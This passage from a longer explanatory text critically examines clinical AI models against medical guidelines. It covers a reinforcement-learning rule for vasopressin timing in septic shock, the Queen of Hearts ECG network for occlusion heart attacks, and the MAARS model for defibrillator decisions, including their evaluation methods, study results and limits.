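Once the estimates settle, the rule is to pick the action with the higher Q. Suppose the man with the kidney infection is now on 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the model estimates Q at 41 for starting vasopressin and 39 for waiting. The software recommends starting. The extra two points might represent a better chance of survival or only a quicker fall in his norepinephrine dose, and the doctor would see the same recommendation either way.

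Vasopressin almost by definition produces some of the changes that the reward counts as improvement, because it raises blood pressure and lets doctors lower the norepinephrine dose. The SOFA score depends partly on that dose, so the reward may count the same change twice. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies, notes that in trials vasopressin and similar drugs improved secondary outcomes such as the dose of norepinephrine-like drugs, while the evidence that they save lives is of low certainty. The reward deducts nothing for cost or for harm to fingers and toes. The sepsis panel did weigh that harm, and in its pooled trials the risk was nearly three times as high with vasopressin, although the interval ran from 0.84 to 9.82 and the certainty was low.

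The Bottom Line considers the point values arbitrary and gives an example. A patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 survival points. A patient who dies there after 44 hours earns 44 and loses 20, which also leaves 24. With the discount included, the patient who died scores slightly higher, at about 22.8 points to 21.4. No guideline panel would publish a scale on which these two patients could tie, although the other components of the reward would usually separate them, since a recovering patient earns points for improving organ function.

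### Judging a rule from treatment it did not choose

No doctor in these records gave vasopressin because the rule recommended it. To estimate how patients would have fared under the rule, the researchers turned to off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the performance of a new treatment rule from old records. Their method, weighted importance sampling, looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule would have done, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. In its standard form, the estimated reward under the rule is:

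V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

G is the total discounted reward in one patient's record, and w is the weight of that record. The weight is a product with one factor for every hour:

w = (π₁/b₁) × (π₂/b₂) × … × (π_T/b_T)

Here π is the probability the rule assigns to the action the doctor took in that hour, and b is the probability that doctors would choose that action for a patient in that state. If the rule always selects a single action, π is 1 when it agrees with the doctor and 0 when it disagrees, so one disagreement reduces the weight of the whole record to zero.

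In an invented example, doctors match the rule in any given hour with probability 0.7, independently of the other hours. After ten hours, only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the records still match throughout. Out of 10,000 patients, about 280 would decide the result, or about two if the records ran for 24 hours. The remaining records also get very different weights. A ten-hour record gets a weight of 35 if each of the doctor's actions had a probability of 0.7, but 1,024 if each had a probability of 0.5. One patient who did well after unusual treatment can therefore outweigh dozens who had more typical treatment.

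OVISS kept more records than this because real hours are not independent, and because the rule and the doctor can no longer differ once the doctor has started vasopressin. By the paper's own counts, the rule recommended vasopressin at some point and the doctors also gave it in 2,362 patients, but the starting hour was the same in only 338. Subtraction suggests that neither the rule nor the doctors ever started it in about 500 others. If a full match means the same starting hour or no start by either, roughly 850 of the 10,217 external records match, or 8%.

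The researchers estimated the probabilities b with a second model that imitates the doctors. The Bottom Line criticizes them for not reporting how accurate the imitation was. It also objects that the method gives the least weight to records in which the doctor and the rule diverged. Those records are probably of the difficult patients, for whom a doctor would most want to know whether the rule is reliable.

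The best-known predecessor, the AI Clinician of 2018, had the same difficulty. This reinforcement learning model advised raising or lowering fluids and vasopressors in intensive care. Its developers also relied on past records when they concluded that it selected treatments that were on average better than those of human clinicians. A model that chooses doses has more ways to differ from a doctor than a model that advises only "start" or "wait". If the chance of a match were 0.3 at each step, about six records in a million would match at all ten of ten steps. Limiting OVISS to one decision made its claim easier to test, but also made it less useful at the bedside, where the decision on vasopressin interacts with several others.

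### What the rule would have changed

The external records came from 10,217 patients in three collections: one Boston hospital, 208 hospitals across the United States, and 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas their doctors gave it to 31%.

| Records | Doctors gave vasopressin | Rule recommended it | Doctors' median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | Rule's median dose at start (µg/kg/min) |
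|---|---|---|---|---|
| All external patients | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 208 US hospitals | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pennsylvania | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rule also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were less ill, at a median SOFA score of 7 and a lactate of 2.5 millimoles per litre, compared with 9 and 3.6 when doctors started it. The difference in timing was small, with a median start four hours after the onset of shock under the rule and five hours under the doctors, and in Boston the rule's start was an hour later than the doctors'. Although the study is about timing, the rule differed more from doctors' practice in which patients should get the drug at all.

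Doctors also differed in when they started vasopressin. In the California hospitals that supplied the training records, they started it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.14 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.60 in Pennsylvania and 0.20 under the learned rule. The rule's apparent discovery about early treatment may therefore partly reflect California practice in the training records. That practice can't fully explain it, because the California doctors gave vasopressin to only a quarter of their patients.

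In the external records, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. It also did better on each component of the score, including mortality, which partly addresses the worry that its advantage came only from points for lower norepinephrine doses. In the 628 California patients whom the researchers had kept out of training, the advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. These patients most resembled the training group, so one would expect the rule to do well there, but the interval is too wide to show whether it did.

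For deaths, Kalimouttou and colleagues instead used a regression that compares hours in which care matched the rule with hours in which it did not. They weighted each hour based on how likely such a patient was to get the treatment they got, so that the two sets of hours would be alike on everything in the records. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to whole stays, a 40% risk of death would become about 35%. The odds of needing a kidney machine were less than half as high (odds ratio 0.47), and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

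This regression is a useful complement to the points estimate because it does not discard a record at the first disagreement. But because the rule and the doctors chose so differently, some of the rare hours when they matched would get enormous weights. The researchers capped the weights to prevent this. Capping introduces its own bias, so The Bottom Line would have liked to know how many weights they capped.

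### How easily the result weakens

The asthma problem from the pneumonia records could also arise here. Suppose a blocked ureter caused the man's kidney infection, and one team drains it within the hour while another waits until morning. The quicker team may well start vasopressin sooner too. Its patients would die less often because of the drainage, but in the regression the benefit would appear to come from vasopressin. The records did not include the source of infection or when clinicians controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention in general.

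They calculated an E-value of 1.46 to show how strong the effect of such a factor would have to be. The standard formula for a common outcome gives the same value. The square root of the odds ratio of 0.81 gives an approximate risk ratio of 0.90, which inverts to 1.11, and the E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or 1.46. Delayed drainage could explain the entire association if it made death 1.46 times as likely and was also 1.46 times as common among patients whose care departed from the rule. These are minimum values, and if one of the two links is weaker, the other has to be stronger. But 1.46 is not a large ratio for something as important as treating the source of an infection. The same calculation gives only 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect.

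When the researchers also adjusted for the characteristics of hospitals and intensive care units, the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania records was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They call this consistent with the main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect. They also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. They found none, which is reassuring. In a related test, they evaluated an arbitrary policy of giving everyone vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock and found no link with mortality. That policy is a strange choice for a test that should show no effect, because the researchers conclude in favour of early vasopressin for nearly everyone.

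The result depends more than it should on choices made in training. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included the possibility of no effect. With that factor, a point of reward 24 hours away is worth 0.29 instead of 0.79, so the training gives much less weight to whether the patient survives the week. A factor of 0.99 is arguably better for a disease that kills over days, but the dependence on two other choices is harder to defend. The association also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the components of the reward equal weight. Nothing about septic shock makes an hour the right interval, or makes an improvement in the SOFA score worth exactly three times an improvement in lactate. A finding that doctors are going to act on should survive changes like these, although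 losing significance does not prove that the rule is useless.

*ABC'S of AI* also objects that the benefit is larger than previous trials would suggest, citing a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. This objection seems weaker given that the OVISS result, converted to a risk ratio, is about 0.90, close to the sepsis panel's own pooled estimate of 0.89 for adding vasopressin. These estimates measure different things, because the trials compared giving the drug with not giving it, while OVISS compared following the rule with departing from it. Still, the size of the effect alone is no reason to reject the study.

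A better reason for caution is that starting at a low norepinephrine dose is nearly the same as starting in a less ill patient. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, discusses a study in which patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often. He concludes that survival depended on how sick patients were at that moment, not on the exact timing. OVISS adjusted for recorded signs of severity hour by hour, so differences in severity are less likely to bias its result than they would a simple comparison. It could not adjust for what doctors notice at the bedside but don't record.

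### What the ranking of inputs explains

Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to make the rule easier to understand with SHAP, a feature attribution method. SHAP ranked four inputs as the most influential when the rule recommended starting vasopressin: the time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

An intensive care doctor would probably have guessed the same four inputs. The ranking does not show the levels at which they change the recommendation, or how they combine. A single norepinephrine threshold would not describe the rule, because the middle half of its recommended starts came at doses from 0.08 to 0.45 µg/kg/min. If the rule recommended vasopressin for the man with the kidney infection at 0.10 but recommended waiting for his neighbour at 0.40, neither doctor could learn why from the list of four inputs.

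Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that following the rule might help because vasopressin may make up for the body's shortage of the hormone, raise the filtration pressure in the kidneys, or spare the heart from high doses of norepinephrine. These are good reasons that a colleague could check and dispute. However, they are reasons to give vasopressin to patients in shock, and they would apply equally if a doctor started it two hours later. Kalimouttou and colleagues explain the choice of hour only by suggesting that the rule may pick up "subclinical features" that doctors weigh differently.

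The Bottom Line says that learning a rule without physiological reasoning allows new insights but requires extra checks that the output is safe. It raises particular concern that fitted-Q iteration can recommend an action that no doctor ever took in the same state, and that the researchers applied no penalty for this. The estimate of Q for such an action is an extrapolation, much like a prediction model's output for a combination of findings that is rare in its training data.

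An opaque rule would be unnecessary if a short, readable one worked as well. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three simple rules: start when lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per litre, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg more than 12 hours into the shock. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' actual decisions. But each rule waits until the patient is very ill or the shock is well established, so the results are as consistent with earlier treatment being better as with a complex rule being needed. The three rules did not include the obvious alternative, starting at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2 µg/kg/min. The policy of starting everyone at two hours was a simple early rule and showed no benefit, but it ignored how much norepinephrine each patient needed.

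### What the guideline says about timing

The sepsis guideline has never told doctors to start vasopressin at a particular norepinephrine dose, although some readers think it has. According to *ABC'S of AI*, the guideline before the 2026 edition suggested vasopressin for patients whose mean arterial pressure stayed too low on norepinephrine, and noted that some doctors start it when the norepinephrine dose is 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. *Acute Kidney Injury in Sepsis* paraphrases the advice as adding vasopressin instead of raising the norepinephrine dose. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* presents the remark about practice as advice, writing that the guideline "recommends" starting at approximately 0.25 to 0.50. Peltan and colleagues more carefully call the range a suggestion based on experience and say that the guideline defines no evidence-based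 threshold. They also point out that the range is hard to reconcile with VASST, where only the patients on lower norepinephrine doses seemed to benefit.

The 2026 edition suggests adding vasopressin for adults with septic shock "on escalating doses of norepinephrine". The rising dose is now the trigger, but the recommendation itself gives no threshold dose. It is conditional, and the certainty of evidence is moderate. Prescott and colleagues based the recommendation on nine trials with 1,439 patients, more than half of them from VASST. Together, the trials gave a risk ratio for death of 0.89 (0.79 to 1.01). Patients on vasopressin probably had less atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

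In the commentary below the recommendation, the panel reported that 85.1% of its members add vasopressin in this situation, and that those who use it start at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with the middle half between 0.2 and 0.5. The next sentence cites OVISS and calls the panel's dosing similar, giving doses of 0.20 for the learned rule and 0.37 for the clinicians. The panel had decided in advance that such descriptions of members' practice are not guidance, and it asked for research on the norepinephrine dose and the stage of shock at which to add vasopressin. It left out the larger difference between the rule and the clinicians, which is that the rule would have given vasopressin to almost three times as many patients.

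### How far this is a conflict

Suppose the man with the kidney infection is on 0.20 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and the dose is rising. The rule and the guideline both recommend vasopressin. His doctor would prefer to wait until the dose reaches 0.40, and she can also claim to be following the guideline, because it doesn't specify how far the dose should rise first. The rule therefore conflicts with the doctor's preference but not with the guideline.

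The OVISS rule may be closer to the guideline than the doctors were on whether to give vasopressin at all. 85% of the guideline panel add it when norepinephrine is escalating, while the doctors in the records added it in 31% of patients. The comparison is rough, because many of those patients may never have needed a rising dose of norepinephrine. When the guideline and the model agree that a patient should have vasopressin, the doctor can rely on the panel's published reasons and doesn't need the model's. But she has no reasons from either the panel or the model for the exact moment to start.

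For a patient on a low, steady dose of norepinephrine, the rule may recommend vasopressin when the guideline's condition doesn't apply. A quarter of the rule's starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08, where many patients don't seem to be escalating. The guideline doesn't address adding vasopressin for them. It recommends norepinephrine as the first drug, but these patients are already on it.

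The clearest conflict would be the opposite case, in which norepinephrine is rising and the rule advises the doctor to wait. The rule never recommended vasopressin for 13% of the external patients, about 1,300 people, and the published counts suggest that doctors gave it to roughly 800 of them. Some of those doctors may have started it before the rule would have. But if any of these patients were on escalating doses of norepinephrine, the rule contradicted a conditional recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. The study's support for the rule is also weakest here. Randomised trials support the guideline, but the study showed no visible advantage to following the rule, because its findings were neutral when the researchers restricted the analysis to patients for whom the rule advised against vasopressin throughout.

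### Two trials of earlier vasopressin

The 2026 panel pointed to two trials that may settle when to start vasopressin. The first, VASSPR (registered as NCT06217562), covers 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from the month's policy for any patient. Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients, enough to detect a fall in 28-day deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%, and planned to close enrolment at the end of July 2025. In January 2025 the safety board reviewed interim results and advised continuing. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* still listed the trial as ongoing in December 2025, with a completion date of 31 July 2026 and a deadline for reporting results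 a year later.

The second trial, NoVa (NCT06464510), is larger and began later. *Norepinephrine and Vasopressin for Rescue Versus Early Vasopressin for Vasopressor Dependent Sepsis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, gives a target of 2,800 patients who have been on norepinephrine at 0.05 to 0.25 µg/kg/min for one to 24 hours. One group gets vasopressin immediately, and doctors then try to reduce or stop the norepinephrine. The other group gets vasopressin only if the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.5 µg/kg/min. The trial was still recruiting when its sponsor, a Brazilian hospital, updated the entry in January 2026, according to DecenTrialz's page of the same title.

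Both trials compare fixed thresholds and do not test the learned rule. Better outcomes with the lower threshold would support starting vasopressin earlier, as the rule generally recommends, but would weaken the case for using the rule, because a nurse can apply a threshold of 0.1 without software. In NoVa, the comparison is also with unusually late treatment, since the higher threshold of 0.5 is well above the 0.3 at which the typical panel member starts. If the thresholds made no difference on average, supporters of the rule could still argue that early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, and that a model is needed to identify which patients are which.

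That argument needs a trial that randomises whether a patient's doctor sees the rule's recommendation. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials. The Bottom Line, despite its criticisms, would welcome a real-world test, preferably of a model updated with newer methods, with a person checking that the decisions are not dangerous. Some of the tools for such a trial are already being developed. The Cleveland Clinic is recruiting 300 patients for a pilot, described in DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, in which software inside the electronic record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. The pilot mainly tests whether the software can get doctors to start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses in the two groups.

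## Heart tests read by neural networks and the guideline thresholds they contradict

The vasopressin rule is hard to judge because nobody can see how the same patient would have done if the drug had started an hour earlier. A blockage in a coronary artery, one of the vessels that supply the heart muscle, is easier to check. In a test called angiography, a cardiologist injects dye and sees on an X-ray, often the same day, whether blood is getting through. When a neural network and a guideline disagree about a heart attack, angiography can show which was right.

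### What the millimetre criteria measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Each heartbeat appears as a sharp spike when the main chambers contract, followed by a rounded T wave as they recover. The line between the two, the ST segment, is normally level with the baseline. When a coronary artery closes, the injury to the heart muscle often raises this segment. If it rises far enough, doctors diagnose an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and call a catheter team, which threads a thin tube into the artery to reopen it.

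ST elevation is measured in millimetres of ECG paper, where one millimetre is a tenth of a millivolt. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria from the current guideline that require at least 1 mm of elevation in two neighbouring leads. In two leads on the front of the chest, where healthy people often have some elevation, the threshold is 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. The criteria do not apply to patients with a pacemaker rhythm, a thickened heart or a fault in the heart's electrical conduction called left bundle branch block.

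A doctor can check this rule with a ruler, but it detected only 43% of blocked arteries in a pooled analysis cited by Lindow and colleagues. About a quarter of patients whose heart attack does not meet the criteria have a complete blockage, and they often wait much longer for treatment. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* cites earlier work in which physicians applying the rule agreed poorly with one another and 36% of their calls to the catheter team were unnecessary.

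Some cardiologists therefore want to replace STEMI with occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack caused by a newly blocked or nearly blocked artery, whatever the ECG looks like. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* points out that STEMI is named after an ECG pattern rather than the problem in the artery, as OMI is. In *Reply*, McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues (2025) write that even their critics agree that the old division is outdated, but disagree about what should replace it.

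The 2023 European and 2025 American guidelines still use ST elevation as the main trigger for an immediate procedure, though both treat a few other ECG patterns as equivalent. They also recommend angiography within two hours for patients without ST elevation who are in obvious danger, for example from shock, a dangerous heart rhythm or chest pain that persists despite treatment. A patient whose ST elevation falls below the millimetre threshold can therefore still qualify for an immediate procedure if someone notices that she fits an exception.

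### How Queen of Hearts reads the tracing

Queen of Hearts is a neural network made by the Slovak company Powerful Medical. Most ECG machines already print an interpretation, produced by programs that *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* describes as sets of "if-then" instructions written by people. Queen of Hearts instead receives the voltages from all 12 leads and learns its own features. Its developers trained it on more than 18,000 ECGs, using the state of the arteries on angiography as the right answer. The training did not require it to use millimetres of ST elevation, so it can detect an occlusion on an ECG that doesn't meet the guideline criteria, or find none on an ECG that does.

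*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes an early version with about 210,000 weights, which is very few for a neural network but far too many for a doctor to follow. Some 60,000 of them belong to layers that slide small filters along the tracing to detect shapes, and the other 150,000 combine the results into a score between 0 and 1. The shapes it detects may lie outside the ST segment. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that heatmaps for a different network, trained on ECGs from Stockholm, highlighted the end of the T wave.

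*International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test. Among 2,222 patients, the model detected 80.6% of occlusions, ECG specialists detected 73.0%, and the millimetre criteria detected 32.5%. The specialists had slightly fewer false alarms than the model.

Powerful Medical sells the model as part of PMcardio, a phone app that interprets photographs of ECGs. Powerful Medical's *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2026) calls the app a certified Class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class in Europe. The European certificate does not cover the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration makes its own decision.

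### A patient whom only the model flags

One patient in the Swedish study was a 68-year-old woman with an occlusion. Her ECG did not meet the millimetre criteria, and the machine's built-in program attributed its shape to early repolarisation, a harmless variant. Queen of Hearts gave her a score of 0.93, well above its usual cut-off of 0.5. The researchers ran the model years after her visit, so it did not affect her care. If her doctor had seen the score while the woman was still in the emergency department, the doctor would have had to decide whether it was enough to call the catheter team, and what to tell them.

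Hospitals differ on whether an emergency physician can call the team for a patient who does not meet the criteria. At the Houston centre studied by Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, she can do so on her own authority. The cardiologist can cancel the call but rarely does. At a hospital that insists on the criteria, she would have to persuade the cardiologist first.

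She could not tell him what the model had seen in the tracing. She could tell him how often it is right about patients like this one, and the Swedish study is the best source for that. It covered 24,511 people who came to five emergency departments with chest pain, 467 of whom (1.9%) had an occlusion. The model detected 52% of the occlusions and the criteria 23%. The model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 51%, against 17% for the criteria. From the counts that Lindow and colleagues report, one can also work out what happened when the two conflicted:

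| Model | Millimetre criteria | Patients | Patients with an occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Met | 149 | 100 (67%) |
| Flags | Not met | 331 | 143 (43%) |
| Does not flag | Met | 462 | 7 (1.5%) |
| Does not flag | Not met | 23,569 | 217 (0.9%) |

The woman is among the 331 patients whom only the model flagged, so on this evidence her chance of an occlusion was about 43%, compared with 1.5% for all patients who did not meet the criteria. The probability for a real patient could be higher, because the study included everyone with chest pain and had no information about how typical the pain was.

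A 43% chance of a blocked artery seems enough to justify an urgent phone call. If the artery is blocked, heart muscle dies while the patient waits, but if it isn't, she may have an invasive procedure at night that could have waited until morning or that she didn't need. Of the 237 patients the model wrongly flagged, 133 were still having a heart attack, though without an occlusion.

The doctor can also look for her own evidence by repeating the ECG after a few minutes or using ultrasound to see whether part of the heart wall has stopped moving. If the pain persists despite treatment, the guideline's exception applies and the conflict disappears. The cardiologist can check and dispute any of these findings, although the doctor might not have looked for them without the model's score.

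The Swedish figures probably make the model look slightly better than it is when patients meet the criteria but the model does not flag them. Only seven of these 462 patients had an occlusion. But software had measured the ST segments, and no human checked them. Doctors had correctly ignored most of the criteria's false alarms, so the model was being compared with a literal version of the guideline that few doctors follow. When Lindow and colleagues added the equivalent patterns, the extended criteria detected 41% of occlusions, much closer to the model's 52%, but only 14% of their alarms were correct.

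One of those seven patients, a 62-year-old man who met the criteria and had an occlusion, scored 0.49. A doctor who saw that score would hardly treat it differently from 0.51, but the software can also report just "positive" or "negative", and she would then see only "negative". The model missed 224 of the 467 occlusions in total, so a negative result does not justify overruling a worrying ECG or sending a patient home.

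Doctors were already worried about many of the patients the model flagged. Among patients with an occlusion, the median time from ECG to angiography was 2.8 hours for those with a positive score and 19 hours for those with a negative one. Even so, only 21 of the 243 correctly flagged patients had angiography within 90 minutes, so the model could still save time.

### Results from other hospitals

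The developer, Powerful Medical, helped produce much of this evidence. Three of the Swedish study's authors own shares in the company, including Robert Herman, its chief medical officer. They helped design the study and interpret the data. The company ran the model without knowing the diagnoses, did not classify the patients and did not fund the work. Herman was also the lead author of the 2023 evaluation and of the US registry study (Herman, Mumma and colleagues, *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*).

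The registry study looked back at 1,032 patients for whom three US hospitals had called the catheter team. Angiography and blood tests confirmed that 601 of them had a heart attack of the kind the team treats. On the first ECG, the model identified 553 of the 601 (92%) and standard triage identified 427 (71%). The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* also reports that false alarms fell from 42% to 8%. The model correctly cleared 81% of the 431 patients without such a heart attack (its specificity), so it must have wrongly flagged about 82 of them, or 19%. The 8% therefore makes sense only as a share of all 1,032 calls.

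A doctor or paramedic was already concerned about every patient in the registry, so the study cannot show how the model performs on patients whom nobody suspected. The reductions are also hypothetical because the model influenced none of the calls, and *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes them as "modeled rather than observed". In an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), the cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli wrote that the developers had built the model to find blocked arteries, not STEMI, and that it needs prospective testing.

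Cooper and colleagues studied 304 calls at the Houston hospital where they all worked. The company ran the model without seeing the results of angiography. The model and the millimetre criteria disagreed about 100 patients, and the model was right about 82 of them. It would have prevented 86 of the 118 unnecessary calls, but it would also have cleared 20 of the 186 patients who did need the team. A hospital that let it veto calls would therefore have avoided roughly four false alarms for each true case it turned away. The model did worse after cardiac arrest, when resuscitation itself disturbs the ECG, correctly clearing only nine of 16 false alarms. Among patients whose ST changes had no clear explanation, it cleared only five of 14. Cooper and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it as a stand-alone test. The hospital was also one of the registry's three centres, so some patients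 may appear in both studies, and the results don't fully corroborate the registry's.

The least favourable result comes from Porto. Alves, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested the model on 812 patients admitted with a heart attack, 679 of whom had an occlusion. The model detected 58.9% of the occlusions, compared with 59.8% for the hospital's cardiologists and 54.2% for the millimetre criteria. The cardiologists also had slightly fewer false alarms than the model. The model's sensitivity was higher in Porto than in Sweden, but its lead over the criteria was five percentage points, compared with 29 in Sweden.

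Differences between patients probably explain part of this. In southern Sweden, ambulance crews took people with obvious ST elevation straight to the catheter laboratory or heart unit, so the emergency departments saw mainly less typical cases, for which the criteria work badly. Still, the Porto result weakens any claim that the model reads ECGs better than an experienced cardiologist. The model may add little in a hospital where a cardiologist reads every ECG within minutes, but more in one that relies on a junior doctor at night.

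According to NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack*, an Italian study tested a certified ECG algorithm, unnamed in the report, on 1,490 patients without ST elevation in Bolzano. The algorithm detected 77% of occlusions, missing 27, and raised 17 false alarms. Doctors reading the same ECGs identified 42%. The researchers enrolled patients prospectively, which is better than using old records, but at only one hospital.

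### DIFOCCULT-3

None of these studies shows that patients do better when doctors act on the model's output. DIFOCCULT-3, a randomised trial of about 6,000 patients at 18 centres in Turkey, comes closest to testing this. It assigned cardiologists to one of two approaches, and patients received the approach of the team on duty. One group of teams followed the usual STEMI rules. The other looked for occlusions using clinical judgement, Queen of Hearts and bedside ultrasound, and treated suspected occlusions immediately.

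Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025) reported that, for occlusions without typical ST elevation, the new approach cut the time from ECG to reopening the artery by nearly five hours and improved blood flow afterwards. The company expected to report the main outcomes, deaths and readmissions after one year, in 2026.

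In a later analysis, *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, Aslanger and Aggul (2026) examined the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation to see whether the guideline's exceptions for high-risk patients make up for the occlusions that the millimetre criteria miss. Under the usual rules, the exceptions identified 98 of 1,287 occlusions, while teams using the new approach identified 811 of 1,274.

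The exceptions clearly did little in practice, but the benefit of the new approach is harder to measure. Those teams classed 1,115 patients as needing immediate treatment. The published counts imply that about 304 of these were false alarms, out of 921 patients without an occlusion. That gives a specificity of about 67%, whereas the abstract reports 79.9%. The trial also tested several measures together, so if its patients do live longer, the cause could be the ultrasound or the instruction to look harder. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists another randomised trial (NCT07077057) that should separate these effects better, because it tests AI-assisted ECG reading in patients who do not meet the criteria. It measures the time to treatment and the size of the heart attack.

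### Who should get a defibrillator

In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a usually inherited disease that affects one in 200 to 500 people, the heart muscle grows too thick. Most people with it live normal lives, but in some the heart suddenly goes into a chaotic rhythm and stops pumping. An implanted defibrillator can detect the rhythm and end it with a shock. Doctors have to decide who needs one before the first such episode.

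The American guideline uses a list of risk factors. The main ones are a close relative who died suddenly, a heart wall at least 30 mm thick, unexplained fainting, weak pumping and a bulge at the tip of the heart. Short runs of fast beats and extensive scarring count for less. The European guideline uses a calculator, HCM Risk-SCD, which estimates the five-year risk of sudden death from age, fainting, family history, runs of fast beats and three heart measurements. A doctor should consider a defibrillator if the risk is 6% or more, and may consider one if it is between 4% and 6%.

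Scar tissue in the heart conducts electricity unevenly, and a signal that circles around it can set off a dangerous rhythm. Doctors can see the scar on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with a contrast agent, but a guideline has to reduce it to something like "extensive". MAARS, a neural network from a team at Johns Hopkins University, takes in health records, the results of heart scans and the raw three-dimensional scar images, so it can use the scar's shape and position as well as its amount. The team developed and internally tested it on 553 patients, then tested it on 284 from another centre.

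The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in 2025 that MAARS predicted sudden cardiac death with "89% accuracy", compared with about 50% for clinical guidelines. The table in the same article shows that 0.89 was the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. The model's accuracy was 80%. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* also mistakenly gives 89% as the accuracy. *From Molecules to Machines* reports that the AUC fell to 0.81 at the second centre.

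The table is more interesting than the headline. In the internal test, the American guideline identified 89% of the patients who went on to have the event and MAARS only 79%. But the guideline also picked out 69% of the patients who did not have it, against 18% for MAARS. The last three columns below apply these rates to an invented group of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would have a fatal rhythm without a defibrillator:

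| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk patients who get a defibrillator | At-risk patients missed | Unneeded defibrillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American guideline | 89% | 31% | 36 | 4 | 662 |
| European guideline | 95% | 15% | 38 | 2 | 816 |
| MAARS | 79% | 82% | 32 | 8 | 173 |

Natalia Trayanova, the senior author, said in a statement from Johns Hopkins that the guidelines were "not much better than throwing dice". On these figures, the guidelines lead to too many implants but miss fewer deaths than the model does. In the invented group, switching from the American guideline to MAARS would spare 489 people a device they didn't need and leave four more people unprotected. An unneeded defibrillator can become infected or deliver painful shocks by mistake, and the patient may have it for decades. Anyone who thinks a preventable death is more than about 120 times as bad as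 an unneeded implant should still prefer the guideline.

This comparison is rough. Doctors implant far fewer devices than the table implies, because both guidelines mostly recommend considering a defibrillator and allow for the patient's wishes. The model would also miss fewer people if its cut-off were lowered. A version that used only the scar images identified the same 89% as the American guideline, but flagged 25% of the other patients, compared with the guideline's 69%. If that result held up elsewhere, this version would be better than the guideline, and most of the improvement would seem to come from the scar.

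It may not hold up, because there were few events. All the sensitivities in AuntMinnie's table correspond to whole numbers out of 19, which suggests that only about 19 patients had the event. If so, the American guideline identified 17 of them and MAARS 15. A difference of two patients is far too small to show which method misses more deaths. heise online's *Predicting cardiac arrest* likewise reports that the small number of sudden deaths made the model hard to validate, and says hospital use is still a long way off.

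### Hours or years

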